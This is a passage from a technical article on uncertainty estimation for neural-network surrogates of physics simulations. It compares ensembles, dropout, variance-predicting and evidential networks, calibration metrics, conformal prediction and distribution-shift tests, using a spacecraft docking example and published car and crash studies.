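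The spread can also be too large, because it describes the scatter of single networks, while the prediction is their average. If the five errors were independent and had no common part, the average would have a standard error of only 0.051/√5, or 0.023 N. The five forces alone aren't enough to determine which situation applies.

Engineers could make the networks more diverse by training each one on a different random sample of the training runs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their results worse. A sample of N runs drawn with replacement from a set of N contains only about 63 percent of the distinct runs, so each network learns from less data. That loss would be serious for a plume surrogate, because each of its training runs can take days.

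Snapshot and checkpoint ensembles take less computation than training several networks separately, because all their members come from one training run. A snapshot ensemble saves several versions of a network during training and raises the learning rate after each save so that the parameters move away from their current values. A checkpoint ensemble keeps the versions from the last few rounds of ordinary training. In both cases the saved versions resemble one another, so their predictions differ less than those of separately trained networks but are no more accurate. Someone who reads only the standard deviation could mistake the single-run ensemble for the more accurate one.

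### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's internal units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Normally all the units stay on after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching some off during prediction. The engineer runs the same input through the network perhaps 20 times, with a different random selection each time, and takes the mean and standard deviation of the outputs.

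Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave this procedure a theoretical basis. In Bayesian statistics, the training data leave a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best set, and each random selection of units acts as an approximate draw from that range. Their full formula for the predictive variance has two parts:

σ²(x) ≈ sample variance of the passes + 1/τ, with 1/τ = 2Nλ / [(1 − p) l²]

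N is the number of training cases, λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters, p is the probability of switching a unit off, and l is a length scale the engineer assumes in advance. The second part is the same for every input. Many implementations, including the one Tangsali and colleagues tested, report only the first part.

The dropout rate p largely determines the size of the uncertainty estimate. For example, a final layer might have 100 units that each contribute 0.0025 N to a predicted force of 0.25 N. Dropout switches off each unit with probability p and scales up the others to keep the average at 0.25 N. The standard deviation across passes is then 0.025 √(p / (1 − p)) N, which is 0.006 N at a dropout rate of 5 percent and 0.025 N at 50 percent, even though the prediction and the data are the same. In a real network, training would also adjust the parameters to the rate, but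 this would not necessarily cancel the effect.

The mathematical function inside a network's units also affects its uncertainty estimates. Gal and Ghahramani trained two types of dropout network, which differed in this function, on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and used them to predict later values. Far from the data, both types gave nonsensical predictions, but their uncertainty estimates were larger. The paper's figure shades two standard deviations around the prediction for one type and eight for the other, to make the uncertainty visible.

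Engineers can look for good rates by trial and error, but the number of combinations soon gets out of hand. The crash surrogate of Tangsali and colleagues has 18 places where dropout acts, so testing just three rates at each would take 387 million trainings. Concrete dropout, which Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, introduced, learns the rates during training instead. An ordinary unit is either on or off, so a tiny change in p has no smooth effect that the training could follow. Concrete dropout replaces the switch with a number between 0 and 1,

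d = sigmoid{[log(p / (1 − p)) + log(u / (1 − u))] / t}

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, the sigmoid function squeezes any value into that same range, and t is a small constant such as 0.1. Most values of d fall close to 0 or 1, so the unit still behaves much like a switch, but d changes smoothly with p.

Two effects then determine each rate. Random switching makes the predictions noisier, which increases the training error and pushes p towards zero. An added term in the objective rewards randomness and pushes p towards 0.5. Gal and colleagues derived the weight of this term from the size of the network and the amount of data. In their test on a noisy straight line, the rates fell from about 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. In the NVIDIA version the engineer chooses the weight, so the error bars still depend partly on that choice. The default weight is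 zero, which turns the term off. The rates can then fall towards zero, which reduces the reported uncertainty.

The uncertainty estimate can also depend on when training stops. Tangsali and colleagues kept the version of their crash surrogate from the 30th round of training because it predicted the validation cases most accurately, but the dropout rates were still changing after that.

The worst failure occurs when engineers leave dropout off during prediction. Neural network libraries have an evaluation mode that turns dropout off, and engineers normally select it before making predictions. For Monte Carlo dropout, they must then turn the dropout layers back on. If they forget, all 20 passes give the same answer and the standard deviation is exactly zero at every point. NVIDIA warns that the program reports no error when this happens. In the docking example, the surrogate would output 0.25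 N with zero uncertainty, and the firing would pass any rule that counts standard deviations to the limit. Rejecting a standard deviation of zero would catch this mistake, but not dropout rates that have collapsed to nearly zero.

### Networks that predict their own variance

A network can also have two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The squared error used in ordinary training contains no σ, so engineers replace it with the negative logarithm of the normal distribution's density, leaving out a constant:

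L = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x)

The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises an error that is large compared with the variance. For a fixed error e, the loss is smallest when σ equals |e|. If the error is 0.05 N, a predicted σ of 0.05 N gives a loss of −2.5. The loss rises to −1.4 if σ is five times too large and to 7.9 if it is five times too small, so it penalises overconfidence much more heavily than excessive caution. The network predicts σ without access to the actual error, so in practice σ² settles near the average squared error of cases the network treats as similar.

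The network learns σ from its errors on the training data. A large network may fit its training runs almost perfectly and so learn a very small σ, even though its errors on new cases are larger. The loss also does nothing to make σ increase for inputs far from the training data.

A second problem affects the predictions themselves. Training corrects μ in proportion to (μ − y)/σ². Where the fit is poor, σ² rises, the corrections shrink, and the network may never learn that region properly. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) traces poor fits to this mechanism. Suppose the typical error is 0.1 N near a sharp pressure peak and 0.02 N elsewhere. Once σ matches those errors, an error near the peak produces a correction 25 times smaller than an error of the same size elsewhere. The proposed remedy is to multiply each training case's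 correction by σ^(2β). A good starting point is β = 0.5, which reduces the factor of 25 to 5. With β = 1, the correction to μ is the same as in ordinary squared-error training.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues combined this approach with an ensemble. Each of M networks predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and the total variance is

σ²(x) = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first sum is the average predicted variance and the second is the disagreement between the networks. In the docking example the second sum has a square root of 0.046 N. If every network also predicted a standard deviation of 0.04 N, the total would be √(0.04² + 0.046²), or about 0.061 N. On a small artificial data set of 20 noisy points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that an ensemble trained on squared error, which reports disagreement alone, gave worse uncertainty estimates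 than networks trained with the loss above. A buyer should therefore ask whether a supplier's "deep ensemble" includes the first sum, which the one that Tangsali and colleagues tested leaves out.

### Evidential regression

Evidential regression tries to get both parts of the variance from one network in one pass. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) proposes a version in which the network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, for each quantity. The prediction is γ, the residual variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance, which more data could reduce, is β/[ν(α − 1)]. The epistemic part is the residual part divided by ν, which Amini and colleagues interpret as a number of imaginary observations that support the prediction. On nine small data sets, their method matched or beat dropout and ensembles on likelihood scores and took about a quarter to a third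 of the time.

The division between residual and epistemic uncertainty has a weak basis, because the network uses four numbers to describe a curve that needs only three. Training fits a Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, to the solver results. The distribution has a squared scale of β(1 + ν)/(να) and 2α degrees of freedom, so different pairs of ν and β can give the same curve. With α = 3, the pairs ν = 4, β = 0.0032 and ν = 1, β = 0.002 give the same curve and the same total standard deviation of 0.045 N. Any solver result therefore fits both pairs equally well, but the first pair divides the total into 0.04 N residual and 0.02 N epistemic, while the second gives 0.032 N for each.

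A penalty in the training objective, proportional to |y − γ|(2ν + α), breaks the tie in favour of a smaller ν. Fully minimising the objective would drive ν to zero and label the entire variance epistemic. In practice, how much of the variance is reported as epistemic depends on the weight of the penalty and on when training stops. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the weight also affects the overall size of the uncertainty, which is too small without the penalty and too large if the weight is too high.

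Critics reached similar conclusions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) attributes the method's apparent success to the way its uncertainties converge during training. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites work showing that the objective has a degenerate optimum, and describes the good results as a likely side effect of the optimisation. The estimates can still be useful for choosing which candidates to test next. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) reports that chemists used them to train a predictor of molecular properties with fewer samples and to guide a search for antibiotics. These tasks mainly require the estimates to rank candidates sensibly, but checking a predicted force against a limit requires an uncertainty that is accurate in newtons.

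### Computing cost and sampling error

In the car study, Tangsali and colleagues built the three methods around the same main network, so it is easy to compare how much computation each one needs. The last column gives the random error in the standard deviation itself.

| Method | Training runs | Stored models | Passes per prediction | Sampling error of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
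| Gaussian process | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Concrete dropout | 1 | 1 | 20 | About 16% |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | 5 | About 35% |

On the ground, four extra trainings may add little computation for a company that has already run a solver thousands of times. On board, 20 passes of half a second each would take ten seconds, unless the computer can run several at once. The Gaussian process needs only one pass, though it adds some computation to it.

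The percentages come from an approximate formula for S independent draws from a normal distribution, in which the relative error of the standard deviation is 1/√(2(S − 1)). The error shrinks slowly as S grows, so reaching 5 percent would take about 200 passes. Dropout allows this because the engineer can choose the number of passes after training, but each new ensemble member needs another training run. The networks in an ensemble are not truly independent draws, so 35 percent is only a guide. The Gaussian process has no sampling error because it gives the same answer every time for the same input, but its features or kernel may still introduce errors.

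In the docking example, suppose the standard deviation across an unlimited number of networks is exactly 0.05 N. Under the same ideal assumptions, 95 percent of five-member ensembles would give a standard deviation between 0.017 N and 0.083 N. With a prediction of 0.25 N, the limit of 0.40 N could appear to be anywhere from 1.8 to 8.6 standard deviations away, depending only on the random starting parameters. With 20 passes, the standard deviation would fall in a narrower range, between 0.034 N and 0.066 N.

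Statisticians allow for this by widening the interval when the sample is small. For five draws, the multiplier for a 95 percent interval on the next draw is 3.04 instead of 1.96. This raises the top of the interval for the five forces above from 0.35 N to 0.405 N, just over the limit. The correction treats the solver's answer as a sixth network's prediction, so it doesn't account for an error that all the networks share.

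The pattern of uncertainty across a surface can settle after fewer dropout passes than its exact size. For one aerofoil, Tangsali and colleagues compared maps of the standard deviation from 5, 10 and 20 passes with a map from 40. The rank correlations, which equal 1 when two maps put all points in the same order, were 0.86, 0.94 and 0.98 respectively. The correlation between the uncertainty and the actual error rose from 0.57 with 5 passes to 0.65 with 20 and 0.66 with 40. For this aerofoil, ten passes would have been enough to show roughly where the prediction was least accurate, but the standard deviation at any single point would still have had a sampling error of about 24 percent under the ideal formula.

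## Checking that the intervals are the right size

Engineers can check the 0.05 N standard deviation in the docking example only against solver runs not used in training, whichever method produced it. For each held-out case i, they have the solver's result yᵢ, the prediction μᵢ and the reported standard deviation σᵢ. The error is eᵢ = yᵢ − μᵢ, and the standardised error is zᵢ = eᵢ/σᵢ. For the docking prediction, a solver result of 0.36 N would give a standardised error of 2.2. The checks need many cases because one such result is little evidence that the standard deviation is wrong. Even when the errors are normal and the standard deviations are right, about one error in twenty exceeds 1.96 standard deviations.

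### Four measures

The z-RMS is the root mean square of the standardised errors:

z-RMS = √[(1/N) Σ zᵢ²]

A value of 1 means the errors are, overall, as large as the reported standard deviations. A value of 2 means the errors are twice as large, so the surrogate is overconfident.

Coverage is the fraction of results that fall inside the stated interval. For a 95 percent interval based on the normal distribution,

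Coverage = (number of cases with |eᵢ| ≤ 1.96σᵢ) / N

and the value should be close to 0.95. Coverage counts misses but ignores how large they are. If 95 of 100 standardised errors are 0.5 and the other five are 10, the coverage is exactly 95 percent, but the z-RMS is 2.3. Those five cases could each break a solar array.

Coverage also rewards intervals that are too wide to use. A surrogate that attached ±10 N to every force would cover every result and help nobody. Even a coverage of exactly 95 percent is easy to fake, by making the interval infinitely wide in 95 cases out of 100 and giving the other five a width of zero. Engineers therefore also look at sharpness, which is the average reported standard deviation:

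Sharpness = (1/N) Σ σᵢ

A smaller value is better only between surrogates with similar accuracy and coverage.

The negative log predictive density (NLPD) penalises intervals that are too narrow and intervals that are too wide:

NLPD = (1/N) Σ [½ log(2πσᵢ²) + eᵢ² / 2σᵢ²]

Apart from a constant, this is the loss used to train a network to predict its own variance, but computed on held-out cases. Lower values are better. In the invented comparison below, three surrogates make the same normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 0.05 N, and differ only in the standard deviation they report.

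| Reported σ (sharpness) | z-RMS | Coverage of the 95% interval | NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 N | 2.5 | 57% | 0.13 |
| 0.05 N | 1.0 | 95% | −1.58 |
| 0.15 N | 0.33 | Almost 100% | −0.92 |

The widest intervals have the highest coverage, but for a prediction of 0.25 N, the top of the interval would be 0.54 N. A rule that keeps the whole interval below 0.40 N would then forbid the firing needlessly. The NLPD is lowest for the correct standard deviation. Its absolute value depends on the units, so only differences between surrogates are meaningful. A more accurate prediction also lowers the NLPD, so it can't replace the other three measures.

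### The car study

Tangsali and colleagues applied these measures to DrivAerStar, a data set of simulated airflow around cars with three kinds of rear end. They trained their surrogates only on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. They used 3,252 fastback shapes for training and 813 for validation, and reserved 100 of the validation shapes for calibration. The test sets contained another 100 fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 estate cars. The air speed and density were the same for every car. At each point on the surface, the surrogates predicted the pressure and the three components of the friction force per unit area, for a total of four output channels.

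The three uncertainty methods had similar accuracy, with an overall pressure error on the test fastbacks of 21 to 23 percent of the overall size of the pressure. Differences in the interval results therefore come mostly from the reported standard deviations.

The team then calibrated each method with one scale factor per output channel. The factor is the z-RMS on the n calibration observations for that channel:

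s = √[(1/n) Σ eᵢ²/σᵢ²]

Every later standard deviation in that channel is multiplied by s. If a surrogate's errors are three times as large as its standard deviations, s is 3, and a reported 0.05 N becomes 0.15 N. The prediction itself stays the same. The z-RMS on the calibration data is then exactly 1 by construction, so only the separate test cars can show whether the correction works. These are the results for the test fastbacks:

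| Method | z-RMS before | Coverage before | Scale factors | Coverage after | NLPD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1.25 | 90.0% | 1.19 to 1.40 | 94.9% | 0.91 |
| Concrete dropout | 4.27 | 51.1% | 3.62 to 5.01 | 94.8% | 1.24 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.05 | 68.1% | 2.61 to 3.44 | 95.4% | 1.32 |

Before scaling, nominal 95 percent intervals from dropout missed about half the solver's values. The comparison favours the Gaussian process because only its total uncertainty included the residual variance. Without that term, its average standard deviation would have been 0.89 in the data's units, compared with 3.09 for dropout and 5.23 for the ensemble. A buyer who knew only that a product used a Gaussian process would not know whether its uncertainty estimates included the residual variance.

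After scaling, coverage for all three methods was within half a percentage point of the target. When Tangsali and colleagues trained the Gaussian process and dropout surrogates three times each from different random starts, and calibrated each run separately, the z-RMS on fastbacks stayed within about 1 percent of 1. Coverage no longer separates the methods, but the NLPD does. The Gaussian process's NLPD was 0.33 lower than dropout's, which means it gave the solver's values about 1.4 times the probability density, on a geometric average. Its pressure predictions were slightly less accurate than dropout's, so its advantage probably came from interval widths that better matched the sizes of the errors.

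The size of the correction differs between problems. Tangsali and colleagues found that dropout had a z-RMS of 1.18 before scaling on aerofoils at angles similar to those in training, compared with 4.27 on cars. The scaling factors for fastbacks also did not work equally well on the other car body styles.

Coverage of 95 percent over surface points could also mean, for example, that the intervals miss at 5 percent of the points on every car, or that they miss at every point on five cars in a hundred. Neighbouring points on a car tend to be wrong together, so the test contains about 100 independent pieces of evidence, not millions. Tangsali and colleagues therefore resampled whole cars instead of points to estimate the sampling error of their results.

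Before scaling, dropout's intervals covered 51 percent of the values. If its standardised errors were normal with a z-RMS of 4.27, the intervals would have covered only 35 percent. Even the smallest scale factor, 3.62, would imply only 41 percent. The errors must therefore include many small values and some very large ones, and scaling by a constant cannot change the shape of that distribution. Coverage at 95 percent hardly reveals the problem, because many heavy-tailed distributions also have about 95 percent of their values within 1.96 standard deviations.

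The shape of the error distribution matters much more further from the prediction. The double exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, has 94 percent of its values within 1.96 standard deviations, compared with 95 percent for the normal. But the chance of an error more than three standard deviations above the prediction is 0.7 percent, compared with 0.13 percent for the normal. The limit in the docking example is three reported standard deviations away, so the team could pass a coverage test at 95 percent and still estimate the risk of exceeding the limit at a fifth of its true value.

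### A bumper beam with five test runs

Few spacecraft teams will have thousands of solver runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) tested dropout and an ensemble with a number of runs closer to what they will have. Chavare, who also supplied the crash data for the NVIDIA study, ran 90 simulations of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier, varying the thickness of the beam's two parts. The surrogates trained on 85 runs and predicted the other five. The test checked whether the movement of one point on the front of the beam was within two standard deviations of the prediction at 101 moments during the crash.

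The two methods ranked in the opposite order from their ranking for cars. Dropout's bands covered all the solver's values in all five runs, while a ten-member ensemble's bands covered 42 percent on average. The ensemble was still more accurate, with an average error of 2.9 percent against dropout's 4.5 percent.

In two runs, nine of the ten networks made almost identical errors, so the bands were only 2.4 and 3.7 millimetres wide and covered 5 and 6 percent of the values. Coverage in the other three runs was 65 to 67 percent, partly by luck, because the tenth network had trained badly and its poor predictions widened the bands to 10 or 11 millimetres. According to the published table, those three runs also have one thickness above the stated design range, so they may not be ordinary test cases.

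Chavare calls the dropout bands well calibrated, but the target was about 95 percent coverage, and bands that are too wide would also give full coverage. The bands were 13 to 15 millimetres wide for a peak movement of about 180 millimetres, which Chavare considers narrow enough for screening designs. The dropout settings may explain part of the reversal. Chavare started the dropout rates at 10 percent instead of 5 and weighted the term that rewards randomness ten times as heavily as Tangsali and colleagues did for cars.

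The 505 comparisons come from only five curves, so the test is weak evidence that the dropout bands are safe. A band that contained the whole curve in only 55 percent of possible designs would still succeed five times in a row about one time in twenty. The test is good evidence that this ensemble was overconfident, because a sound 95 percent band would very rarely miss almost an entire curve twice in five runs.

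The crash test of Tangsali and colleagues also used few runs, with eight for calibration and seven for testing. At 185 points around the driver and passenger, scaling raised dropout's coverage from 46 to 98 percent and the Gaussian process's from 83 to 93 percent. It also increased dropout's average standard deviation from 10 to 32 millimetres.

### Split conformal prediction

Scaling by the z-RMS still relies on the factor 1.96 from the normal distribution. Conformal prediction avoids this by taking the width of the interval directly from the ranked errors on held-out cases. The split version, which separates the calibration data from the training data, works as follows:

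1. Set aside n cases that played no part in training, and run both the solver and the surrogate on them.
2. Give each case a score that measures the error. The simplest score is |y − μ|. If the surrogate reports a standard deviation, the score can be |y − μ|/σ.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the accepted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
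4. For a new case, report the interval μ ± q with the first kind of score, or μ ± qσ with the second.

With 100 calibration cases and a target of 95 percent, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, so q is the 96th smallest score. Suppose the 96th smallest standardised error in 100 held-out plume cases is 2.6. The interval for the docking prediction is then 0.25 ± 2.6 × 0.05, or 0.12 N to 0.38 N, compared with 0.15 N to 0.35 N under the normal distribution.

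A counting argument shows why this works. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the 100 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks when all the scores are ranked together. The chance that it is no larger than the 96th smallest calibration score is therefore 96/101, or 95.05 percent. The 95th score would give only 94.06 percent, which is why the formula contains n + 1 instead of n. In general, if no two scores are equal, the chance of coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This holds for any error distribution and any surrogate, though a bad surrogate gets wide intervals.

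A docking team mainly cares about forces above the prediction. It can take the 96th smallest of 100 signed scores, (y − μ)/σ, and get an upper bound that the solver's force exceeds in at most 5 percent of cases. With the two-sided interval, the same 5 percent includes forces above and below the interval, in unknown proportions.

The counting argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this requirement. Several common ways of choosing calibration cases violate it. If the calibration runs cover distances from 2 to 20 metres evenly, but the software mostly makes predictions between 2 and 4 metres, the new cases are harder than the calibration cases. One hundred snapshots from a single simulated approach resemble one another more than they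 resemble snapshots from the next one. Training cases are also unsuitable, because the surrogate's errors on them are usually smaller than on new cases.

### What coverage in a new regime requires

Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction*, tested the method on surrogates for waves, fluids, fusion plasmas and weather, some with more than 20 million output values. They calibrated every output value separately. With a target of 90 percent, average coverage after calibration was between 89 and 95 percent in all their experiments. For one wave surrogate with dropout, calibration raised coverage from 4 to 90 percent. Calibration can also narrow intervals. On a simple one-dimensional problem, it reduced the coverage of dropout's intervals from 97.5 percent to about 91 percent.

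Gopakumar and colleagues compared scores based on absolute errors, standardised errors and quantile regression. In quantile regression, separate networks predict the lower and upper ends of the interval, and the score measures how far the solver's result lies outside them. For the wave surrogate, all three scores gave coverage of about 89 percent or more, but the average interval width, in normalised units, was 0.132 with quantile regression, 0.013 with absolute errors and 0.012 with standardised errors. Checking coverage alone would have missed this tenfold difference in width.

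Gopakumar and colleagues claim that coverage holds even when a surrogate predicts physics it was not trained on. In one experiment, the surrogate learned fluid flow at one viscosity and then predicted flow at a tenth of that value. The original 90 percent intervals covered about 8 percent of the results. Calibration raised coverage to about 90 percent, but it used solver runs at the new viscosity. The counting argument requires only that the new cases be exchangeable with the calibration data, so it still applied even though those cases were unlike the training data.

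The guarantee failed when the calibration data came from the wrong regime. A surrogate that predicted camera images of plasma in a fusion experiment kept its coverage on discharges similar to the one used for calibration but lost it on a dissimilar one. A docking team can therefore get valid intervals for a new client satellite from a surrogate trained on another, provided the team first runs the solver on the new satellite. One hundred runs of 48 hours each would take 200 days on a single processor, and an onboard computer can't do them when a satellite has an unexpected shape.

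Predictions in the new regime can also be poor even when the intervals have the right coverage. Gopakumar and colleagues tested a large general-purpose physics model on plasma simulations, which it had never seen, and a smaller version that had been trained further on such simulations. Calibrated intervals from both covered about 90 percent of the values, but the larger model's were four times as wide. The smaller model's result has a flaw, because the team reused the further training data for calibration. They justify this by saying that only performance in that regime matters, but the model had already fitted those cases, so the counting argument doesn't apply. Measured coverage was still 89.8 percent, so the reuse did little harm in this instance.

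### Small calibration sets

The 95 percent in the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. But the team draws only one set and uses the same q for every prediction. If its 100 cases happen to be easy, q is too small, and coverage stays below 95 percent for the rest of the mission. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for surrogates of compute-heavy simulations, such as those of aircraft.

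For continuous scores, the long-run coverage C that results from one calibration set follows a known distribution, the beta distribution:

C ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

With n = 100 and k = 96, C averages 95.05 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. It has a 44 percent chance of falling below 95 percent, and one team in twenty would get less than 91.1 percent. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues simulated 10,000 calibration sets for an artificial surrogate and found the spread the formula predicts.

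Their remedy is to choose a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and then pick the lowest rank that satisfies both. For a coverage of at least 95 percent with 95 percent confidence, the rank m must satisfy

P(C ≥ 0.95) ≥ 0.95, with C ~ Beta(m, n + 1 − m)

With 100 cases, this gives the 99th smallest score instead of the 96th. With 1,000 cases, it gives the 962nd instead of the 951st, so the two methods converge as the data grow. With fewer than 59 cases, even the largest score is not enough, because 58 independent results have a 5.1 percent chance (0.95⁵⁸) of all falling within a bound whose true coverage is 95 percent.

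The stronger guarantee makes the intervals wider. If the 99th smallest standardised error in the invented plume data is 3.4, the top of the docking interval rises from 0.38 N to 0.42 N, which is above the limit. A team can narrow the interval by accepting lower minimum coverage or lower confidence, but Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues stress that the team has to assess that choice for each use. The team should choose before it sees whether the firing passes.

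The team could apply the same algorithm to measured forces so that the intervals also cover the solver's own error, but the algorithm would need about as many measurements as it now needs solver runs.

### Average coverage and a single docking

Even with an unlimited calibration set, 95 percent coverage is an average over cases. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten the plume misses the edge of the solar array and the force is easy to predict, while in the tenth it strikes the edge and the force is hard to predict. Intervals that cover 99 percent of the easy cases and only 59 percent of the hard ones cover 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 95 percent overall. If a given docking is one of the hard cases, the relevant figure is 59 percent. Gopakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for each prediction would be preferable, but cite a proof that this is impossible in general without further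 assumptions.

The crash test shows how this can happen with real surrogates. Two of the seven test runs involved a strong rebound, and the Gaussian process's errors in them were 3.5 times as large as in the other five, even though the designs were within the training range. The calibrated standard deviations were practically the same in both groups. The overall z-RMS was 0.99, which looks almost perfect, but if the standard deviations were all equal, it would be about 0.5 for the five ordinary runs and 1.7 for the two with a strong rebound. The intervals were therefore too wide for most of the runs and too narrow where the surrogate was least accurate.

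Standardised scores help when the reported σ rises and falls with the error. In a weather experiment by Gopakumar and colleagues, one surrogate predicted solar radiation without a standard deviation. Calibration on its absolute errors gave intervals whose width depended on the forecast's lead time but not on the time of day, so they could be wide even at night, when the radiation is close to zero. A second surrogate also predicted a standard deviation, and its calibrated intervals were narrow at night and wider by day. Both had the same guarantee, but the second surrogate's intervals fitted the individual forecasts better.

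A team can also calibrate separately for groups of cases, such as firings that strike the edge of the array and firings that don't. The guarantee then applies within each group, but each group needs at least 19 calibration cases of its own to give a finite 95 percent interval, because with fewer the required rank is larger than the number of calibration cases. If a team divides 100 cases into five groups of 20, it has to use the largest score in each group. The average coverage is still about 95 percent, but each group has a 5 percent chance of a true coverage below 86 percent. Difficulty can also vary within a group, since an edge strike at two metres may be harder to predict than one at five.

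Intervals with the right error rate across all firings can have a higher error rate among the firings a planner approves. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 firings, and the solver's force lies above the interval in 25 of them, or 2.5 percent. The planner approves only the 200 firings whose whole interval is below the limit. Underestimating the force makes approval more likely, so the 25 errors may be concentrated among the approved firings. If all of them were, the error rate there would be 12.5 percent. Any rule that selects low predictions creates the same tendency. The team can guard against it by fixing the approval rule first and then calibrating only on independent cases that pass it.

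### Rare events

An operator who must not damage a client's satellite will want a miss rate well below 5 percent. In conformal prediction, the rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ can't be larger than n, so n must be at least (1 − α)/α, which is 99 cases for 99 percent coverage and 999 for 99.9 percent. With fewer cases, the only interval that satisfies the guarantee is infinitely wide. With exactly 999, the bound is the largest error in the calibration set, so a single unusual run determines the width of every interval. At 48 hours per run, 999 runs would take one processor about five and a half years.

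A team can also test the decision rule directly, by counting how often the solver's force exceeds the limit in firings that the rule approves. Suppose the true rate of such exceedances is p. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 percent, the team needs enough trials to make a clean record unlikely at that rate:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

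Showing with 95 percent confidence that the exceedance rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials with no exceedances, or 473 trials if the test allows one. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 trials with no exceedances. A team must set the number of trials and the permitted exceedances before testing, because if it plans for 299 trials and keeps adding more after a failure until the test passes, it no longer has 95 percent confidence in the result.

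The trials must also be independent draws from the firings that the spacecraft will face. A thousand time steps from one approach, or a thousand points on one solar array, don't count as a thousand trials. If the trials use solver runs instead of real firings, the team has to allow separately for the solver's own error.

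## Inputs unlike the training data

A calibrated standard deviation of 0.05 N is the right size only for dockings like those the team used to check it. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a surrogate is used on and those in its training or calibration data. Examples include a client satellite with a new kind of solar array and an approach from an angle that the solver runs left out. The surrogate still returns a force and a standard deviation in the same format. A large standard deviation could flag the unfamiliar case for someone to check. If the standard deviation also grew in proportion to the error, the interval would still be wide enough. A surrogate can flag unfamiliar cases without making its intervals wide enough, or the reverse, so engineers measure the two separately.

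### Detection and growth

To measure detection, engineers collect some familiar cases and some deliberately unfamiliar ones, and give each a score, such as the reported standard deviation averaged over the whole surface. They then calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random unfamiliar case has a higher score than a random familiar one:

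AUROC = (pairs in which the unfamiliar case scores higher) / (all pairs)

Tied pairs count as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three familiar dockings have standard deviations of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06 N, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.04 and 0.08 N. The unfamiliar docking has the higher standard deviation in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

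A score with a high AUROC can still make a poor alarm. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar cases follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.88, a threshold that 5 percent of familiar cases exceed would catch only about half of the unfamiliar ones. If one case in a hundred is unfamiliar, about nine alarms in ten will be false, and operators may start to ignore them.

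For the other property, Tangsali and colleagues define a growth ratio:

GR = (σ_shifted / σ_familiar) / (RMSE_shifted / RMSE_familiar)

Here σ is the average reported standard deviation in each group and RMSE is the root mean square error. If the error triples from 0.05 to 0.15 N while the standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.075 N, the growth ratio is 1.5/3, or 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that the uncertainty grew by the same factor as the error, but the uncertainty can still be too small. For example, standard deviations half as large as the errors in both groups would also give a ratio of 1.

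Multiplying every standard deviation by a scale factor s, as in the calibration of the car surrogates, leaves the ratio unchanged because s cancels:

(s σ_shifted) / (s σ_familiar) = σ_shifted / σ_familiar

In the example, a factor of 2 would correct the unfamiliar cases, raising 0.075 N to 0.15 N. It would also raise the familiar cases from 0.05 N to 0.10 N, twice what they need, which would rule out harmless firings. No single factor is correct for both groups. A single factor also can't change the AUROC, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order.

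### Cars with a different rear end

Tangsali and colleagues trained their car surrogates only on fastbacks. They chose notchbacks as a mild shift, because their overall shape is close to a fastback's, and estate cars as a larger shift, because their rear ends are blunt. The table gives the AUROC for both body styles, and the growth in pressure error and reported standard deviation for the estates.

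| Method | AUROC, notchbacks | AUROC, estates | Rise in pressure error, estates | Rise in standard deviation, estates | Growth ratio, estates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (total) | 0.514 | 0.719 | 24% | 4% | 0.84 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.451 | 0.650 | 18% | 3% | 0.87 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.562 | 0.883 | 35% | 11% | 0.82 |

No method could distinguish notchbacks from fastbacks. When the team resampled the test cars, every 95 percent interval for the notchback AUROC included 0.5, the value expected from guessing. This failure did limited harm, because the pressure error on notchbacks was only 4 to 5 percent higher than on fastbacks. Flagging every notchback would mostly have meant rerunning the solver for cars whose predictions were already adequate.

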